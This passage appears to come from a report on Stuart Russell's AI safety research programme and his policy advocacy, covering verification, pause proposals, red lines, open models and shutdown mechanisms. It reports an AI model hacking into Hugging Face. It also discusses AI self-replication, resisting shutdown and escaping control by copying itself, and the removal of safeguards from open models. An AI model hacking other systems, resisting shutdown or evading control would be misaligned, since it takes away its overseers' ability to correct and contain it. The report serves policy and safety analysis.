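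Other researchers have used probabilistic programming to improve deep learning instead of replacing it. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and semantic control of large language models via sequential Monte Carlo*, used it to make language models' output satisfy constraints. With this method, small open models outperformed models more than eight times their size. Alexander Lew and Vikash Mansinghka, who co-wrote the SMCP3 paper, also worked on this one. This use of probabilistic programming is more modest than what Russell had in mind, and probably easier for the industry to adopt.

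### Formal verification and "guaranteed safe AI"

A program with clear parts is easier to check than a neural network, but verifying its calculations doesn't prove that its assumptions about the world are correct. Suppose someone verifies that the seismic program calculates its probabilities exactly. If the true rate of false alarms is 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.05, the probability of a real event after two alarms is only 17%, but the program still reports 77%. Large models also introduce approximation error, because sequential Monte Carlo only approximates the probabilities that the model implies.

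In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Russell and Seshia, set out what a proof of safety would require:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

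Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model this way. Proving that a DNA synthesizer will never produce anything dangerous, for example, would require predicting what any sequence does in a human body, which no existing model can do. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to leave out detail and represent its own uncertainty, and a proof can put an upper limit on the probability of harm without ruling harm out.

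This answer is convincing for narrow systems, where engineers can list the dangerous outcomes and measure the relevant quantities. It is much less convincing for the general-purpose AI in Russell's proposal. A specification meant to cover everything people care about would leave something out, as King Midas's wish did. A shorter specification that ruled out a few disasters would be easier to write, but it would guarantee less than Russell's stated goal of "absolute confidence" that AI will act in people's best interests.

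Mathematics largely avoids the difficulty because the theorem is the specification. According to Huiberts, the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, one of the two optimisation results, passed the proof checker Lean. People can therefore trust the disproof without trusting the model that found it. Formal verification can evidently work alongside deep learning when someone can state exactly what counts as correct.

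CHAI pursued the same questions with separate funding from the National Science Foundation, which paid for a workshop in Berkeley in October 2022. The workshop brought together 51 people to draft a research agenda for verifiable, well-founded AI. They included specialists in programming languages, control theory and safety engineering, as well as lawyers and philosophers.

### The credited papers and the project

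Schmidt Sciences lists five papers as products of the project. Besides SMCP3 and the papers on syntax trees and chess, the list includes two about how machines learn and cooperate.

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tried to explain why trial-and-error learning succeeds at some tasks and fails at others. Their measure, the effective horizon, is roughly how many steps ahead an algorithm must search if it judges each position it reaches by acting at random from there. They tested it on 155 environments without randomness, mostly from video games. Its predictions of how much training two standard algorithms would need correlated with the actual figures at 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN.

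*Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for working out which facts about a partner affect one's own best strategy. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, a player needs to know nothing about the other cook in advance. In another, the player must tell apart two kinds of partner, or six when a pot blocks the cooks' view of each other.

SMCP3 directly fits the project because it makes probabilistic programs more practical. The syntax-tree paper partly fits, since it treats the search for a program as inference and produces readable code, but it uses a neural network to search. The chess paper studies the kind of network that the project was meant to replace. It may help people understand such networks, but it does not aim to build an alternative. The other two papers contribute to general theory about learning and coordination. None of the five is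 about assistance games, although Lauffer and colleagues also study players who share a reward.

The acknowledgements show that AI2050 shared the cost with other funders:

| Paper | Support from AI2050 | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Russell's fellowship | Open Philanthropy, Office of Naval Research, Weill Neurohub, a defence fellowship for Laidlaw |
| Lauffer and colleagues | Russell's fellowship | Open Philanthropy's gift to CHAI, federal fellowships for three students |
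| Kapur and colleagues | Part of Kapur's funding, under grant G-22-63471 | Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy fellowships for Jenner |
| Jenner and colleagues | The same grant | Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute |

Neither Seshia nor Cheung co-wrote any of the five papers. None of the papers presents the planned theory of component-based agents or formally verifies an AI system, so the published work contributes least to the part of the plan that was supposed to make AI provably safe.

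The funder's list stops in 2024, but related research has continued. *Sequential Monte Carlo Program Synthesis with Refinement Proposals*, a 2026 workshop talk by Bowers, Barba da Costa and colleagues, combined sequential Monte Carlo with the automatic writing of programs. Lew and Mansinghka were again co-authors, but Russell was not. The same session included a talk by researchers from RWTH Aachen University on verifying sampling algorithms.

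## Russell's public advocacy since the award

Russell campaigned more publicly on AI after February 2022, but nothing links this work to the fellowship's money. Schmidt Sciences describes the fellowship only as support for research, and Russell's longest campaign, against autonomous weapons, began in 2013. In 2023 he asked AI companies to pause for six months, and by 2026 he was calling for a halt that might last a decade.

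### Proof of safety before release

In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted developers to use the time to agree on protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Some readers took the letter as a call to ban research. Russell replied that the technology was moving faster than governments and that a pause would let regulation catch up (quoted in Sharma, 2025).

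Russell was more specific before a US Senate subcommittee that July. He called for a right to know when one is dealing with a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill, and a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. He also wanted companies to have to withdraw any system that broke the rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons.

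Proposals like these became known as "red lines", meaning behaviours so clearly unacceptable that developers should have to show in advance that their systems won't engage in them. In March 2024, Russell and other Western and Chinese scientists agreed in Beijing on a list that included self-replication, power-seeking and serious cyberattacks. In September 2025, CHAI was one of three organisations behind a call for governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. This demand is closer to the fellowship project's "provably safe" AI than to provably beneficial AI.

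Russell's main argument compares AI with other dangerous technologies. In a January interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), he compared AI to aircraft and said companies should have to prove that their systems are safe and beneficial. He often makes the same point about nuclear power, where the operator must show that a serious accident is very unlikely. The US nuclear regulator's benchmark is one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. Russell told Handelsblatt that AI companies themselves put the chance of human extinction, if they reach their goal, at 10%, 20%, 25% or in some cases 50%. Even 10%, spread over ten years, is about 1% a year, which is a hundred times the nuclear benchmark, and extinction would be far worse than a damaged core. But the companies' figures are guesses, whereas nuclear engineers calculate theirs from the ways each part of a plant can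 fail.

Nobody can yet do that calculation for a large language model, and testing is a poor substitute. To show with 95% confidence that a system crosses a red line less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million independent trials without a violation, since (1 − 10⁻⁶)^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05. The trials must also resemble real use, in which some people will search for inputs that cause failures. Critics can also draw a different lesson from aviation, since the United States began certifying aircraft in 1927, more than two decades after the first powered flight, and engineers learned much of what they know about safety from planes that could not have met today's standard.

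Russell answered the first of these objections in the Senate. He said developers might argue that such behaviour is too hard to prevent, but that this was no excuse. He expected provably safe AI to arrive eventually, at which point governments could require it. On this view, a company that can't show its system is safe should redesign it or keep it off the market. As long as the technical dispute over proving safety continues, a strict version of the rule would in effect ban the most capable models. Such a ban would be reasonable if the executives' guesses about the danger are anywhere near right, but would mean giving up a great deal if the danger is small.

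Russell's choice of red lines, at least, has held up well. Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Three years earlier, Russell had asked the Senate for a switch to stop that kind of behaviour.

### The case against a pause

The 2023 letter drew criticism from researchers who study the harms AI already causes. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected the exploitation of workers, the mass use of other people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. A six-month pause would have done little to address these problems.

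Other opponents argue that a pause would benefit whoever ignored it. Russell accepts much of their description of the race. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI as a witness for Musk, paid $5,000 an hour. He told the court that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at many tasks, "would have a very big advantage", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). He called the winner-take-all struggle itself a threat to humanity.

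eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) cites a RAND report that models this competition as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Suppose a side gets 3 if both pause, 1 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it pauses alone. Racing is then always the better choice.

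Russell's estimate of the danger changes the game. If any race carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth −20 to both sides, the average payoffs to one side become:

| Its choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | −2 |
| Race | 1.6 | −1.1 |

Now each side is better off pausing if its rival pauses, though still better off racing if its rival races. Each side therefore needs to be able to check what the other is doing and to believe the danger is real. A government that put the risk at 1% would still prefer to race. Opponents of a pause have good reason to say that a promise from one country or company is not enough. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a statement calling a verifiable pause technically feasible, but an agreement would also need a way to detect secret training runs and a penalty for them.

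Russell's testimony did little to decide the lawsuit. eWeek notes that he was not there to examine OpenAI's corporate documents or internal safety policies, and that Musk was running a competitor. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and, Fortune (2026) reported, did not rule on the merits. Russell's fee is a fair reason to read his testimony with some care, though he had been making the same argument for years without being paid by Musk.

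Russell also backed a stricter proposal in October 2025, when he signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity. Fortune (2025) reports that the ban would last until the technology was reliably safe and controllable. The signatories also wanted strong public support before the ban ended.

By the summer of 2026, people inside the industry were asking for something similar. Nolan (2026) reported that more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had asked the US government to help with a plan to slow AI down. The Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both suggested a pause might be needed.

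This support makes a pause more feasible, but it also strengthens the suspicion that the leading companies would benefit from one. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but cautions against using it as a pretext to entrench American laboratories or escalate rivalry with China. A freeze at the current frontier would protect the laboratories already there. Russell's demand for proof of safety is less open to this criticism because the leaders would have to meet it too, although a rich company could more easily afford the work.

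### Laws and international bodies

Russell spent much of 2023 talking to governments. In *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (2023), he and his staff list a British Foreign Office consultation on existential risk from AI, a meeting at 10 Downing Street, talks with the US State Department and a presentation to Canada's federal government. In April he met the staff of Richard Blumenthal, the senator who chaired the July hearing. The list also covers Singapore, France, Argentina, the Netherlands and China. It shows that Russell had access to officials, but not whether he influenced them.

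His influence is easier to trace at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose AI principles many governments follow. Russell co-chaired its expert group on AI futures and from January 2023 joined meetings to revise the OECD's definition of AI. The old definition referred to "human-defined objectives", while the new one, adopted that November, refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". Russell co-wrote the OECD's public explanation of the change. The new wording fits his concern that a trained system may pursue aims nobody wrote down. It also has legal significance because the European Union's AI Act uses a very similar definition to decide which systems it covers.

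In its progress report, CHAI calls Russell's involvement "instrumental" in getting the Act to class recommender systems as "high-risk", a category that carries strict duties. Russell's group had published research on how these systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, can shift users' preferences. Such shifts are a problem for any design that measures success by those preferences.

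The adopted Act does not support the claim. The progress report is dated 31 May 2023, when the European Parliament was preparing its negotiating position. That position put the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms on the high-risk list, and Russell may well have helped to persuade the Parliament, but negotiators dropped the entry before the Act became law in 2024. The final list covers some related uses, such as targeting job advertisements, but not recommender systems in general. The platforms' systems come mainly under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create.

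The Act also does not adopt his central demand, that developers prove before release that a model will stay within red lines. It does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents.

Russell has also tried to organise researchers, as founding president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The association held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in February 2025, just before governments met in the city for a summit on AI, and its second at UNESCO, also in Paris, a year later. The words "safe" and "ethical" in its name refer to the concerns of two groups that had quarrelled over the pause letter, those who worry mainly about losing control of future systems and those who study the harms of present ones.

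### Autonomous weapons

Russell campaigns against weapons that select and attack people without human supervision. He argues that they will become weapons of mass destruction because one person could launch millions of them. In 2016 a senior US defence official assured him that there was no risk of accidentally creating Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. Russell concluded that articles and slides weren't getting the message across, so he developed *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones hunt down students and other targets. It premiered at a United Nations arms control meeting in Geneva in November 2017 and, by his account to Schmidt Sciences, drew about 75 million views. Since the award he has argued in *Nature* that Russia's war in Ukraine shows the need for a ban, spoken at intergovernmental meetings in The Hague and Costa Rica, and given evidence to a House of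 Lords committee. The best argument against a ban also comes from the war, where jamming cuts the link between drones and their pilots, so an army that gives up autonomy may lose the use of its drones. Inspectors also can't easily tell a remotely piloted drone from an autonomous one when the difference is in the software. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons, its first on the subject, by 152 votes to 4.

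### Loss of control

In 2026 Russell's warnings became blunter. In February he told the news agency AFP that technology executives were in an arms race amounting to "Russian roulette" with humanity, and that governments should pull the brakes (NDTV, *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher*, 2026). In June he told *Der Spiegel* that people were rapidly losing control of AI. According to osna.fm's *AI Apocalypse Warning*, a summary of that interview, he argued that developers don't know what goals their systems have, that a system more capable than people would have every reason to resist being switched off, and that it could act through the internet, robots, laboratories and weapons. He said safeguards might take up to ten years to develop and called for a pause in the meantime. He saw only three long-run possibilities: completely safe AI, no AI, or extinction.

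The argument about switching off is the same one used in the off-switch game. It applies to a system with a fixed goal and enough foresight, but it doesn't show that today's training methods produce such a system. Russell's point that nobody knows what goals today's systems have supports caution more directly than it supports a prediction of conflict.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball rejects the idea that AI will destroy humanity as a story imposed by the AI industry. That may explain why some companies talk about extinction, since it makes their products sound powerful, but it explains Russell's advocacy less well. He has long worked outside the companies, wants rules that would keep their products off the market, and sat on a Future of Life Institute panel that gave nine leading developers largely disappointing safety grades in 2026.

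Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan pose a more serious challenge. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would spread through society slowly, and the three set out their current position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that this will lead to superintelligence. Their priorities are institutional reform and society's resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence.

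If they are right, governments have more time than Russell thinks, and a decade-long pause would delay benefits while leaving institutions as unprepared as before. Their argument is strongest for effects that require cooperation, such as reorganising a hospital around AI, and weaker for an agent that breaks into a computer system, because the victim doesn't have to adopt anything first. Resilience would also help against such attacks, and it is compatible with Russell's proposals.

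Russell has not always forecast imminent danger. In January he told Handelsblatt that there was a 75% chance that the AI investment bubble would burst, because revenue from existing capabilities couldn't justify the spending, and only a 25% chance that the hoped-for breakthroughs would come. By November, AI had solved long-standing open problems in optimisation, and the 25% estimate looked too low.

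### Open models and locks on chips

That month Russell warned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that within a year they could be powerful enough to pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), an English summary of the interview, he argued that users can remove a model's safeguards and use it to create biological weapons, and that nobody can recall a model once it has spread. The kill switch and market recall he had proposed to the Senate would therefore not work on a downloaded copy.

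Defenders of open models reply that regulators should count only the danger these models add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, including Narayanan, compared the risk from open models with what people could already do using closed models or the web. It found too little evidence to conclude that open models added much risk in most areas, including biological weapons. That finding concerned much weaker models, so it doesn't settle whether Russell is right about 2027.

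Open models also let outsiders study AI without a company's permission. Two papers connected to Russell's fellowship are examples. Jenner and colleagues could trace look-ahead in a chess network only because its weights were public, and Loula and colleagues improved small open language models. Closing off the strongest models would leave their makers as the main judges of whether they are safe. Supporters of open models made their case again in an open letter in the summer of 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses at length in *AI #179 Part 2*.

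Russell's suggested remedy is a security lock that manufacturers build into chips and users can't remove. The lock could use proof-carrying code, an existing technique in which a program comes with a proof that it has a stated property, and the machine checks the proof before running it. This approach fits Russell's interest in formal verification and would work even after a model had spread. But someone must write the property and find the proof, and neither is possible yet for "won't help to make a biological weapon". A simpler lock could accept only software signed by an authority, which would give that authority power over what everyone may run. Either kind would need the cooperation of every major chipmaker and wouldn't affect chips already in use.

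Russell also told ERR that AI agents need a universal shutdown mechanism, which he admitted would be hard to build. It would rely on a cryptographic code that a dangerous model couldn't decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. Preventing escape by copying is the hardest of these without the chip lock, since a copy on an unlocked machine could run without the mechanism.

Russell also proposed changing the systems themselves. They should remain uncertain about their goals, as in an assistance game, and put humanity's interests ahead of an individual user's when they lack information. This would give a model a reason to refuse someone who wanted a weapon. It would not settle disagreements about what humanity's interests are, and anyone able to remove a downloaded model's safeguards could try to remove this one through training too.
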